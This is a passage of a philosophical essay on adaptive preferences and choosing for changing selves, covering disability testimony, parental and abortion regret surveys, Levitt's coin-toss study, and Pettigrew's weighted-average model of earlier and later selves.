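A content test gives the verdict most readers will want in this case. But it requires the adviser to have a theory of which lives are compatible with flourishing, and the endorsement standard was meant to avoid needing one. Joan's approval also matters much less, because it counts only when she approves of something the theory allows. Begon points out a similar circularity in Nussbaum's approach. People with reliable preferences are supposed to help decide what goes on the list of central capabilities, but on Nussbaum's view their preferences are reliable only if they value what is on the list.

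One compromise is to put moral conditions on how preferences are formed. Nussbaum discusses an account that asks what people would prefer if they had formed their preferences without fear or traditional hierarchy, and with a sense of their own worth. This requires some values, but fewer than a full theory of the good life. People who disagree about careers can still agree that a frightened person is a poor judge of her own marriage. Nussbaum treats such accounts as useful only so far as they lead to the right preferences. The more immediate problem for advisers is that they can only guess what Joan would say if she had never been afraid, and they may well guess that she would agree with them.

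Khader's practical proposal seems better. Her "deliberative perfectionism" is a method for development workers who suspect that someone's preferences are adaptive. They start from the minimal idea of flourishing, then discuss with the person what a better life would be for her and what stands in its way. An adviser could similarly treat Joan's lack of money as a reason to ask more questions, such as whether she could leave if she wanted to and what she would want for her daughter. The adviser uses a little theory to decide when to ask more, but Joan makes the final judgment. Khader admits that some people will still not prefer to flourish after such a discussion, and that these are the difficult cases for her view. With them, the adviser has to choose between the person's approval and the theory.

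### Disability

A content test can also go wrong because the theory behind it is wrong. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and her later book *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that this happens to disabled people. When physically disabled people say that they value their lives as they are, listeners often treat this as a way of coping with misfortune. According to Lim's *Review of Elizabeth Barnes' The Minority Body*, Barnes concludes that listeners have no good reason to dismiss what disabled people tell them.

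Barnes, following Sen and Nussbaum, calls a preference adaptive if it arose because the person's options were limited and is for something less than the best. Most disabilities do limit some options, so whether a disabled person's contentment is adaptive depends on whether a disabled life is worse. Barnes denies that it is worse in itself. In her view, disability may be good, bad or indifferent for someone, "depending on what it is combined with". Much of her evidence is what disabled people say about their own lives. Anyone who discounts this testimony because they believe disabled lives are worse is assuming what the speakers deny.

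A gay man in a hostile town has fewer options than his straight neighbour, and he says he is glad to be gay. Most of us wouldn't call this an adaptive preference. But a deaf man's gladness at being deaf is related to his limited options in the same way. If we treat the two differently, it is because we already think deafness is bad.

Begon agrees that it would be unjustified and insulting to exclude every disabled person who considers her life a good one. She denies that the capability approach requires this, and uses her distinction between the two senses of "adaptive" to explain why some preferences can still be set aside. For example, a man who uses a wheelchair may be content never to visit the upper floor of his library. The library should still put in a lift, even though he may be rational and right that his life is going well.

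Barnes's argument doesn't make all testimony equally strong. A woman who has been blind from birth knows far better than a stranger whether she likes her life, but she can't compare it with a sighted life from experience. Sighted people who are sure that blindness would be worse have also lived only one side of the comparison. Someone who loses her sight at 40 has lived both, but listeners can more easily suspect her of adapting, because she once preferred to see. Surveys of how disabled people rate their quality of life may show how common contentment is, but they don't settle whether it is only adjustment.

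Joan's adviser could make the mistake Barnes describes. If he thinks paid work is part of every good life, he won't count anything Joan says about being happy at home as evidence against that belief.

### Good for her now, bad for her then

Rosa Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) that an adaptive preference like Joan's can be good for a person when judged from one point in her life and bad when judged from another. She uses Paul's idea of transformative experience. If a transformation leaves someone with an adaptive preference, what she now prefers may be better for her, as she now is, than the life she would otherwise have wanted. But before the transformation, a different one that wouldn't have left her with an adaptive preference might have been better for her.

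Suppose that at 45 Joan rates her life at home 7 and a return to engineering 4. If her firm had let her work part-time, she would have changed in other ways, and at 45 she would have rated that life 9. She should now stay at home, since 7 is more than 4. But at 31 she could in principle have had a better future, and her contentment at 45 doesn't excuse her firm and her husband's family for taking it away.

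This seems right, and it makes it less pressing to decide whether Joan's contentment is genuine. If she asks at 45 whether to go back to work, an adviser can rely on what she now values without claiming that those values arose in a good way. If a younger engineer asks whether to resign as Joan did, Joan's contentment is much weaker evidence. Terlazzo's view still faces the problem of comparing selves, because the claim that Joan lost something depends on her 9 in one life being more than her 7 in the other, and Baumann would doubt that there is any fact about this.

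### Are parents adapting too?

Nobody is forcing the woman of 32 to have a child, but if she has one, she will probably come to prefer the life she has, as Joan and the fox did. As Begon says, all preferences are adaptive in a loose sense, because people form them with some idea of what they can expect to get. We need to know whether anything distinguishes an ordinary parent's preference from the fox's.

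Joan had already lost the option she would have liked best when she resigned, but the woman of 32 could have chosen otherwise. She has a willing partner and enough money, and she can also stay as she is. Still, someone can have an option without seeing it as a real possibility. Robeyns reports a study by Tania Burchardt of people in Britain born in 1970, which found that among 16-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, earlier deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. Robeyns also quotes David Clark, who works on development and thinks the evidence gives "only limited support" to claims about adaptation. At least for decisions about work and education, it would be sensible to ask what someone grew up thinking was possible for people like her.

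Having a child will also close off the woman's option of a childless life, so she might start to think less of that life, as the fox did of the grapes. In the earlier figures, she rates childlessness 6 at 32, but as a mother she rates it 3 and having a child 9. If both sets of ratings use the same scale, the three-point drop could be sour grapes. But even if we restore those points, she still prefers having a child, by 9 to 6.

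A mother may be glad she had a child only because she has talked herself out of valuing what she gave up. Suppose she rates having a child at 5 and not having one at 3, but this adjustment lowered the second rating by three points. Without it, she would prefer not having a child, by 6 to 5. An adviser can't measure this in a real parent but can listen for signs of it. A mother who says that she misses her free weekends and would still choose her son is more convincing than one who says that free weekends were always boring.

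This check covers only half the problem, since people can also overvalue what they cannot change. The mother's rating of parenthood rose from 4 to 9, and some of that rise may come from making the best of an irreversible decision. The woman who stays childless may also adapt, deciding at 50, when she can no longer give birth, that she would never have been good with children. Since both of her later selves may have adapted, the possibility of adaptation gives her no reason to trust one over the other.

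The change may also be less like the fox's if she foresees it. If she knows at 32 that she would come to love being a parent, and has a child partly for that reason, she is doing something close to character planning. A woman who became pregnant by accident and slowly came round to it didn't plan that change, though she may love her child just as much.

In principle, we can identify adaptation by what sustains the preference. A parent is adapting to the extent that she prefers her life because the alternative has gone, rather than because of what is in it, such as her son's company. Both explanations can be partly true of the same person, and a content test won't separate them, because parenthood and childlessness are each compatible with flourishing.

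When someone has changed careers, we can sometimes test whether their contentment is only adjustment by making the old option available again. If the lawyer's old firm offers him his job back after three years of nursing and he turns it down, he isn't staying only because he has nowhere else to go. Joan's firm could make her an offer too. Parents can't return to being childless, so they can only imagine how they would respond to such an offer.

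## How often do people endorse or regret life-changing choices?

Parents can't undo having children, but pollsters can ask them to imagine choosing again. In February and March 2026, IPOL (2026), a research group at the University of Iowa, surveyed 1,000 American adults and asked the parents among them how many children they would have if they "had to do it over". About 53 per cent said the same number, 30 per cent said more, 6 per cent said fewer and 6 per cent said none.

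So most parents endorse having had children, and five times as many would have more children as would have none. The 6 per cent is a rough figure. About 645 respondents were parents, so it represents fewer than 40 people, and sampling error alone could put the true share between 4 and 8 per cent. When a newspaper asked the same question in 1981, 2.2 per cent of parents said none, but that poll covered only Iowa. Families were also larger then, and in both polls parents of one child were more likely than other parents to say none.

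Results elsewhere vary with the country and the question. In Britain, YouGov found that 8 per cent of parents currently regretted having children, most of them only slightly. In a separate survey, 4 per cent said they wouldn't have children if they could do it again. Some parents apparently have regrets but would still make the same choice. Science Norway reports two Polish studies in which 13.6 and 10.7 per cent of parents would not choose to have children again.

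For Germany, Rutgers' *Family Planning and the Fear of Missing Out* puts the share of parents who feel regret at 8 per cent, while the broadcaster DW reported a poll in which 20 per cent expressed it. In the same poll, 95 per cent said they loved their children, so at least 15 per cent must have expressed regret while also saying they loved their children.

*I love my children but, if I could go back in time* (Ivanski, 2026) criticises earlier research on parental regret for relying almost entirely on a single yes-or-no question. A mother who has felt mild regret twice in ten years may have to tick the same "yes" as one who feels it every morning. Ivanski developed a more detailed scale and estimates that around 10 per cent of Canadian parents have regrets, with little difference between mothers and fathers.

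Asking parents whether they regret having children is much better than relying on other people's impressions. When YouGov asked 18,644 Americans how often parents regret having children, 28 per cent said very or somewhat often. Parents thought regret was less common than people without children did, perhaps because they know more about it or because they are reluctant to believe it is common.

### People without children

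These figures aren't directly comparable with the share of people without children who wish they had some, because many people without children never decided against having them. The Pew Research Center (2024), in *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children*, found that 38 per cent of adults without children aged 50 or over had wanted them at some time, while 32 per cent never had. Someone who couldn't conceive or never met the right partner may be very sad about having no children, but she isn't regretting a choice.

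The questions also differ, because a parent is asked about a child she already loves, while a person without children only has to imagine one. Age matters too, because a childless woman of 35 who wishes she had a child may still have one, and surveys will then count her as a parent.

Even if the questions were equivalent, the two groups would differ in what they wanted beforehand. Most people who choose to have children want them, and the woman of 32 leans slightly against. Suppose that 90 per cent of parents had clearly wanted children and 3 per cent of those regret it, while the other 10 per cent had been unsure and 33 per cent of those regret it. The overall rate would be

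0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 33 = 6 per cent,

which matches the American survey. Those figures are invented, but they show that a regret rate of 6 per cent among all parents is compatible with a much higher rate among people like her.

Her reasons for having a child may matter too. The Rutgers research suggests that fear of missing out may be one of the main reasons regretful parents had children. An adviser would therefore learn more from surveys that recorded what parents wanted, and why, before they had children.

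### Letting a coin decide

The economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin (*Heads or Tails*, 2020). Usually heads meant making a change and tails meant keeping things as they were. He analysed 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up with a partner and 415 about having a child. He surveyed people two and six months after the toss.

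Chance decides who gets heads in Levitt's study, so the heads and tails groups should be alike on average before the toss. If they differ later, the coin is the likely cause. Comparing people who quit their jobs with people who stayed wouldn't have shown whether quitting made them happier, because the quitters might have been more confident or had better offers.

Many people ignored the coin. For the decisions that outside raters had judged important, heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to report a change at six months. Levitt's estimates imply that the heads group was then about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only by leading people to make changes, the whole difference must come from the 11 per cent whose behaviour it altered. The average effect of a change on those people is therefore

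0.24 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.1 points.

This is a large effect but an imprecise one. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.4 points.

Levitt also asked people, at two months only, whether they had made the correct decision and whether they would make the same one again. He scored "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and anything else as 0.5. For important decisions, making a change raised the first score by 0.46 and the second by 0.29. At that point there was only weak evidence that the change had made people happier, so they seem to have approved of it before getting most of the benefit.

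The answers to the two endorsement questions also had a correlation of only 0.28 across all decisions (1 would mean they always moved together). Either question would be a reasonable measure of later endorsement, but an adviser who wanted people to say "yes" to one could easily give different advice from an adviser who wanted a "yes" to the other.

The experiment comes close to measuring what Bykvist's diagonal rule requires, which is how people rate the life they actually have under each option. It can estimate the average difference between these ratings among people whose decision depended on the coin toss, though it can't give both ratings for any one person. The comparison assumes that a rating of 7 means the same to someone who has just left a marriage as to someone who stayed. Approval was higher on average among people who made a change, whereas it should have been the same either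 way if these choices had been self-confirming with equal enthusiasm on both sides. This suggests that undecided people may be too cautious.

However, Levitt's subjects weren't typical. Most came through media connected with his *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were undecided, which makes them more relevant to the woman of 32 than a random sample would be, but people who seek out a coin toss to help them decide something as serious as the future of their marriage may be unusually bad at making changes by themselves.

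Many people also dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, partly because the experiment ended before some people were due to take the second. To check for bias, he used reports from friends and relatives whom some participants had named beforehand. According to these reports, people who obeyed the coin were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to answer the surveys than people who ignored it, so Levitt probably overestimated the coin's influence on behaviour. He found no sign that happy people whose coin landed heads were especially likely to answer, which would have been a more serious problem for his estimate of the benefits.

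The friends' reports also help check for self-deception. Someone who has ended a long relationship has a motive to believe that he is happier for it. But when friends rated people's happiness, the gap between those who had made an important change and those who hadn't was about as large as in people's own ratings. This is reassuring, though the friends may just have been repeating what they were told. Levitt says in a footnote that he regrets not asking the friends whether the decision had been right.

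Results for single decisions are much less certain. The estimated benefit of quitting a job was 5.2 points at six months, which is implausibly large, and the confidence interval runs from under 1 to almost 10. The estimate for having a child was slightly negative and consistent with a large effect in either direction. A child conceived after the toss would not normally have been born within six months, so this estimate can reflect the effects of trying for a child or being pregnant, but not of being a parent.

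### Abortion and its refusal

Six months is also a short time for someone's values to change. The Turnaway Study followed American women for five years after they sought an abortion at one of 30 clinics between 2008 and 2010. At each interview, researchers asked the women who had had an abortion whether the decision had been right for them, given their situation, and counted "don't know" as "no".

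*Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* (Rocca, Kimport and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 95 per cent of the women interviewed at each follow-up over the first three years said the abortion had been the right decision. *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (Rocca, Samari and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical model of 667 women to estimate this share at 97.5 per cent a week after the abortion and 99 per cent at five years. The model adjusts for the women's circumstances and for those who dropped out, whereas the 95 per cent is the unadjusted share of the women who answered.

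A week after the abortion, 17 per cent of the women had mainly negative emotions about it and another 12 per cent had mixed ones, so some of them must have been unhappy about a decision they thought was right. Both kinds of emotion faded over the next two years. Women who had found the decision harder were less likely to call it right. In the three-year data, each step up a five-point scale of difficulty roughly halved the odds that a woman did so. But when 99 women in 100 approve, halving the odds only reduces that to about 98.

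Only 37.5 per cent of eligible women agreed to take part in the Turnaway Study, and 71 per cent of those who began it gave an interview in its final two years. Women who expected to regret their abortions might have been less willing to talk about them. *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction* criticises the Turnaway sample and argues for scales more detailed than a yes-or-no question. Its own sample has a similar weakness, because the 1,000 women in it, aged 41 to 45, had volunteered for an online survey panel.

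The question also includes the words "given the situation," so a woman who would have liked a baby but had no money and a violent partner could truthfully answer that abortion was right for her. Like Joan, she may have been choosing among bad options.

Clinics refused abortions to some women in the Turnaway Study because they arrived after the clinics' time limits in pregnancy. Women who arrived just before a limit had made the same choice as those who arrived just after it, but received abortions, so the limits served partly the same purpose as Levitt's coin. *Emotions over five years after denial of abortion in the United States* (Rocca, Moseson and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 161 women who were refused. Their feelings about the refusal became more positive during pregnancy and after the birth. Interviews with 15 of them suggested that bonding with the child and later good events in their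 lives were among the reasons.

Secular Pro-Life, a group that opposes abortion, reproduces more precise figures from a book about the study by Diana Greene Foster, the demographer who led it:

| Time of interview | Women who still wished they could have had the abortion |
|---|---|
| One week after the refusal | 65% |
| After the birth | 12% |
| Around the child's first birthday | 7% |
| Five years after the refusal | 4% |

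The last figure is the least certain, because 4 per cent of 161 is only about six women. Still, the change is large, and much of it happened before or soon after the birth.

Together, these results look much like a self-confirming choice. About 95 per cent of the women who had abortions said they were right to, and by five years about 96 per cent of those refused one no longer wished they had had it. An adviser who relied on later endorsement could cite the first figure in favour of abortion or the second in favour of birth. The questions weren't equivalent, though, because a mother who no longer wishes she had had an abortion may love her child and still think the clinic should have let her decide.

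Rocca and colleagues report that, in the Turnaway Study, being refused an abortion harmed the women's finances and physical health, and their children's wellbeing, but did no lasting harm to the women's mental health. So approval rose even while other measures of how the women were doing got worse. The Christian Institute's *Only 5% of women regret being denied an abortion* quotes Foster as saying that about 5 per cent still wish they hadn't had the baby and "the rest of them adjust". It also reports that Foster, unlike the Institute, doesn't think this shows that the women were better off.

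### Disability

People also come to approve of lives that outsiders expect to be terrible. Gerhart and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, asked 233 emergency care workers to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 per cent of people who had such injuries were glad to be.

One explanation for the gap is that patients and outsiders use words and scales differently. A patient who calls her life good may mean good for someone with her injury. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis and colleagues, 2005) reduced this problem by having people record their mood at the time. For a week, 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people carried handheld computers that prompted them to report how they felt. The two groups' moods were similar, though the healthy people had expected the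 patients to feel much worse. At least some of the gap therefore seems to come from outsiders' mistakes about how patients feel.

Patients can be happier than outsiders expect and still less happy than they used to be. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) used German and British surveys that had followed people since before they became disabled. On average, their satisfaction with life fell and then recovered very little. The study covers people who became disabled as adults, so we can learn little from it about people disabled from birth. It also doesn't show whether the fall came from the disability itself or from things like losing a job.

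Someone who has gone back to their old life may not be a neutral judge of the new one. Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies?*, compared people living with a colostomy, in which surgeons divert the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. Both groups knew what it was like, but the former patients rated life with a colostomy lower. They may have forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients may have been making the best of it. Similarly, a lawyer who tries nursing and returns to the law may judge nursing by a lawyer's standards again, and that wouldn't make his second verdict more accurate than his first.

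### Does choosing something make people like it more?

The women who were refused an abortion adjusted to something they hadn't chosen. Psychologists have also tested whether the act of choosing changes what people like. Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) describes an experiment in which women rated household appliances, chose between two of them, and then rated them again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists took this pattern as evidence that people justify their choices to themselves.

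Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman likes a toaster at 7 and a kettle at 5, but she rates them slightly carelessly and gives both a 6. She then chooses the toaster because she likes it more. If her second ratings are more accurate, she gives the toaster 7 and the kettle 5. The gap between her ratings has grown by two points, although her preferences stayed the same and her choice only reflected them.

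To test this, Chen and Risen had some people rate the items twice before choosing. Their choices couldn't have affected either rating, but the items they later chose still rose relative to the ones they rejected. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of choosing by subtracting this control group's shift from the shift in people who make their choice after the first rating and before the second. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman and colleagues, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the problem and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing seems to change preferences, but by less than the classic design suggested.

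The same mistake is possible with larger choices. Two women might both rate having a child at 5. Later, one has a child and rates it 8, while the other doesn't and rates it 4. Some of this gap may have existed all along and led them to choose differently, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to adaptation or to the transforming effect of parenthood. But the experiments mostly involve small choices, such as between snacks or holiday destinations, so we can't infer from them how much ratings would shift after a choice that someone has to live with for decades.

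### Do people foresee how much they will change?

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues that people underestimate how much they will change, which would make it harder for them to allow for changes in their values. Among more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At almost every age, people reported more change than slightly younger people predicted. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a present-day concert by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

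The study's main weakness is that it compares some people's predictions with other people's memories. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 30, the gap would appear even if 30-year-olds predicted perfectly. For personality, the researchers could compare the remembered changes with those in a survey that had measured one group of Americans twice, about ten years apart, and the two were close. They had no comparable check for values, which matter more here.

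Another objection is that some of the apparent illusion may be reasonable uncertainty about the direction of change. Suppose a woman knows that the importance she gives to her career will change by two points in ten years, but thinks it is equally likely to rise or fall. Her best guess of her future rating is her present one, so she will appear to expect no change even though she is sure there will be one. A better test would ask a large group of people how much they expect to change, then ask the same people again ten years later.

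### How much do verdicts vary when nothing has happened?

Some of the change in people's answers is unrelated to their lives. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this with moral judgments. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as how many children depended on them and how many years of life they would gain. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, all within about two weeks.

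When people saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they went against their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times, for example, had a rate of 20 per cent. People were less consistent on the pairs they found harder, so not all of the variation came from careless clicking.

Judging strangers' claims to a kidney is different from judging your own life, and people may be much more consistent about whether they should have had children. But even a small error rate matters when one answer is rare. Suppose that 4 per cent of parents really wish they had had no children, and that 2 per cent of all parents give the wrong answer by mistake. A survey would then find

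0.04 × 0.98 + 0.96 × 0.02 ≈ 0.058,

or nearly 6 per cent, and a third of the apparent regret would be error. Asking each parent twice, a few weeks apart, would help to separate the two.

The inconsistency also made people's choices harder for AI models to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained models on some of each participant's choices and tested them on that person's other choices. They compared the steadiest participants with those who often changed their answers and seemed to change how they weighed the patients' features. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the second group. When the researchers trained it on a single session, its predictions for that group also tended to get worse over later sessions.

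A developer could respond by giving more weight to recent answers, but this helps only if the recent answers are better. Many of the steadier participants came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They might have been working out what they believed, or getting tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and would also have to ask people for their reasons.

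## Can the verdicts of earlier and later selves be combined?

A developer who can't tell whether someone's recent answers are better than her earlier ones could give weight to both. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes something similar for life-changing decisions, such as whether to adopt a child. He suggests that someone facing such a decision should think of herself as choosing for a group made up of her past, present and possible future selves. These selves have different values, and she should choose by a weighted average of those values. The average can be calculated whether or not the selves are literally different people.

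A *utility* is the value someone gives to an outcome, and an option's *expected utility* is its expected value, as in the formula Paul starts from. If a person's utilities change during her life, she needs to know which ones to use in the formula.

### Simpler answers

One answer is that people's values never really change. Suppose Pettigrew likes lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream best on Fridays, and on Monday a friend offers to deliver one of them on Friday. He should ask for the chocolate. He wants a pleasant taste all week, and only the food that provides it changes. His brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. His reasoning is absurd in the same way, since he would enjoy broccoli by then.

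It is harder to say which value stays the same for Aneri, who would come to value conformity more if she joined the police. Perhaps she always values getting whatever she endorses at the time. We could then score each moment of her possible lives by how far she has what she endorses at that moment.

Pettigrew has two objections to the moment-by-moment score. In the first, Chinara badly wants to have written a novel, but she doesn't much value the process of writing one, and she expects to stop caring about the achievement once the book is finished. If she writes it, she will never have what she wants at the time she wants it. Yet it doesn't seem irrational for her to write it. The second is that the score makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri would have to join the police if the job suited her future values even slightly better than conservation suits her present ones, however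 much she had to change.

Another answer is to follow the preferences people have about their own preferences. Giang values seriousness in everything, but he would like to care a little more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does. It seems reasonable for him to spend more time with her, which will have that effect. Yudkowsky's proposal also relied on preferences of this kind.

But these higher preferences can change too. At 32 the woman may be glad that she prefers a childless life, and as a mother she may be glad that she prefers having a child. To choose between these attitudes she would need preferences at a third level, which might also change. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher preference should win when it conflicts with a lower one. Someone who enjoys reality television and wishes he enjoyed Handel could resolve the conflict by working on his taste in music or by giving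 up the wish. Strohmaier's 2021 review of the book suggests that the appeal to higher preferences deserves more than the three pages it gets, and it may well be useful in a smaller role. If the woman would like to become someone who loves being a parent, she has a reason to give that later self more weight.

A more ambitious answer is that there is one correct set of values, and people's own values are their best guesses at it. Blandine spent years wanting to play in a band and now wants to study particle physics. On this view, she has changed her mind about which is really more worthwhile, so a change in values is a change in belief. That would make some conflicts disappear. Effie is 20 and thinks it equally likely that an army career is worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. She expects to be 90 per cent confident of one figure or the other by the time she is 30. Her estimate will then be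 either

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

She thinks these are equally likely, and their average is 5. It makes no difference whether she uses her present estimate or the average of the ones she expects to have.

Not every later belief deserves this deference. A man who has just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. Pettigrew's main objection, however, is that the view depends on too many facts about value. He accepts that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratch on his finger, but he doubts that there are facts about whether particle physics is more valuable than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. Anyone who believed in such facts would have little use for an endorsement standard, because the answer to the woman's question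 would follow from the correct values, whether or not she ever approved of it.

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks the problem is easy because a person should maximise expected utility by her current beliefs and values. Pettigrew considers this a tyranny of the present self, since a person could then give up her current values only when doing so served them.

### The weighted average

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, distinguishes *local* utilities, which measure what someone values at one time in her life, from the *global* utilities she should use to make decisions. Her global utility for an outcome is

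G(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o).

Here o is one complete way the world might go, including her own past and future. Each u is the local utility that she has, at one point in that history, for the history as a whole. Each w is the weight that her present self gives to her values at that point, and the weights add up to 1. The expected utility of an option a is then

V(a) = p₁G(o₁) + p₂G(o₂) + … + pₘG(oₘ),

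where each p is how likely she now thinks that outcome is if she chooses a.

On Pettigrew's view, the person choosing averages her values over time but uses only her present beliefs about what will happen. This is because all her selves want their beliefs to be true, and her present beliefs should already reflect anything she can learn from her past and future ones. Similarly, you might make a decision for a group using your own estimate of the facts, after hearing what everyone believes. The others may think you got the facts wrong, but they can't complain that you ignored something they care about, as they could if you relied on your own values.

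Averaging also requires more than each self's ranking of the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; no single member's ranking always prevails; and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew avoids this result by using utilities, which also measure how strongly each self prefers one option to another.

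Now take the woman whose choice is self-confirming. At 32 she rates having a child 4 and not having one 6. At 40 she would rate her life 9 with a child and 7 without. For simplicity, suppose that she is certain of this and has only one later self in each future. If she gives that later self a weight of w and her present self the rest, the scores are:

- Having a child: 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w
- Not having a child: 6(1 − w) + 7w = 6 + w

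| Weight on the later self | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | **6** |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | **6.3** |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.7 | **7.5** | 6.7 |
| 1 | **9** | 7 |

She follows her present preference if the later self gets no weight, and Bykvist's diagonal rule if it gets all the weight. The answer changes when the later self's weight passes 0.5. Like the diagonal rule, the average leaves out the mother's low opinion of childlessness.

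She needn't give both possible later selves the same weight. She may easily recognise herself in the childless woman of 40 but struggle to recognise herself in the mother. If the mother's weight is m and the childless woman's is c, having a child scores higher when 4 + 5m is more than 6 + c. If c is 0, m must be more than 0.4, and if c is 1, m must be more than 0.6. The result therefore depends mostly on how much weight she gives the mother she would become.

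It also depends on what the mother's numbers mean. Suppose the woman would use larger numbers as a mother for the same strength of feeling, so that her 9 and 3 are only 4.5 and 1.5 on the scale she uses at 32. Having a child now scores

4(1 − w) + 4.5w = 4 + 0.5w,

which is below 6 + w whatever w is. No weight favours having a child, even though she would prefer it as a mother just as before.

### Putting two selves on one scale

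Rescaling a self's ratings, like converting feet to inches, doesn't change her preferences. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature, where the zero point is also conventional.

When a committee averages its members' ratings, it doesn't matter where each member sets zero, because adding 10 to all of one member's ratings raises every option's average by the same amount. But the mother exists in only one of the woman's two futures, so her ratings affect only one side of the comparison. If 4 is subtracted from both of the mother's ratings, leaving 5 and −1, having a child scores 4 + w, which is always two points less than the 6 + w for not having one. So the woman needs to make sure that her two selves' ratings use the same zero as well as points of the same size.

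*Choosing for Changing Selves* considers several methods, including the 0-to-1 rule that Baumann criticised. Others look for things that the selves value equally. For example, suppose the woman would dislike a month of back pain just as much at 40, as a mother, as at 32. If it takes one point off her ratings at 32 and two points off at 40, a point at 40 is worth half as much, and we should halve her ratings at that age. To match the levels, we could follow Bykvist and set zero on both scales at something each self is indifferent to, such as spending the rest of her life in a coma.

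This is more promising than comparing the selves' views of parenthood, because even a transformative experience leaves many preferences unchanged. But a mother may mind back pain more than she used to because it keeps her from picking up her child, and she may mind the prospect of a coma more because it would take her away from him. The more of someone's life a change affects, the harder it is to find an attitude it leaves untouched.

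The answer here depends too much on the match for an approximate one to be enough. If the mother's ratings are 10 per cent too high, the weight at which the answer changes rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. If they are 10 per cent too low, it falls to about 0.41. If we have to shrink them by more than about 22 per cent, no weight favours having a child. Nobody can measure a person's future enthusiasm this accurately, so the method can only give a firm answer when one option wins by a larger margin.

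### How much should each self count?

Pettigrew thinks the woman must give at least some weight to every self, because she is choosing for the whole person. But she can ignore a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. If she now finds eating meat abhorrent, for example, she can ignore the selves who valued it. She may also owe extra weight to future selves whom the decision will affect most, and to past selves whose sacrifices she benefits from.

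Beyond these duties, she may either give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to her, sharing more of her memories and values, or spread the weight as evenly as possible. The first option usually favours her near-future selves over her distant ones, though having a child could make even next year's self seem remote.

The duty to past selves could matter to the lawyer. At 22 he would have rated a career in law 9 and nursing 2. Now he rates law 5 and nursing 7. If he retrains, he will rate nursing 8, and if he stays, he will still rate law 5. Suppose he gives his younger self a weight of p and divides the rest equally between his present and later selves. The scores are:

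- Nursing: 2p + 7.5(1 − p)
- Law: 9p + 5(1 − p)

Law wins once p is more than about 0.26. It seems strange for a man to stay in a job he no longer wants because of what he wanted at 22. Pettigrew gives the younger self some weight because the savings that would pay for the nursing course may come from years of work he did for the sake of a legal career. That might justify some reluctance to give up the career, but gratitude doesn't obviously require him to continue it. Pettigrew's view doesn't require this either, since it leaves the size of p largely open.

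The result also depends on how many selves are counted. The woman may spend 50 years as a mother, from 32 to 82. If she gives equal weight to each year from 18 to 82, and her ratings before the decision were always what they are at 32, the 14 years before it get 22 per cent of the weight and the 50 years after it get 78 per cent, so she should have a child. If she instead divides her life into one period before the decision and one after it, and gives half the weight to each, the options tie. Pettigrew's formula includes her values at each point in her life, which suggests counting years, but his examples use two selves.

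Assuming that the weights add up to 1 also causes a problem when lives differ in length, because thirty more years at the same rating would add nothing to a life's score. Pettigrew concedes that the assumption is doubtful when the possible lives contain different numbers of selves, and compares the problem to one facing average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise average welfare.

#### Fernando and Fernanda

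Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the theory offers little practical guidance because it leaves people free to choose the weights. She discusses Fernando, who can make a binding commitment now to give 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He would like to do this, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets.

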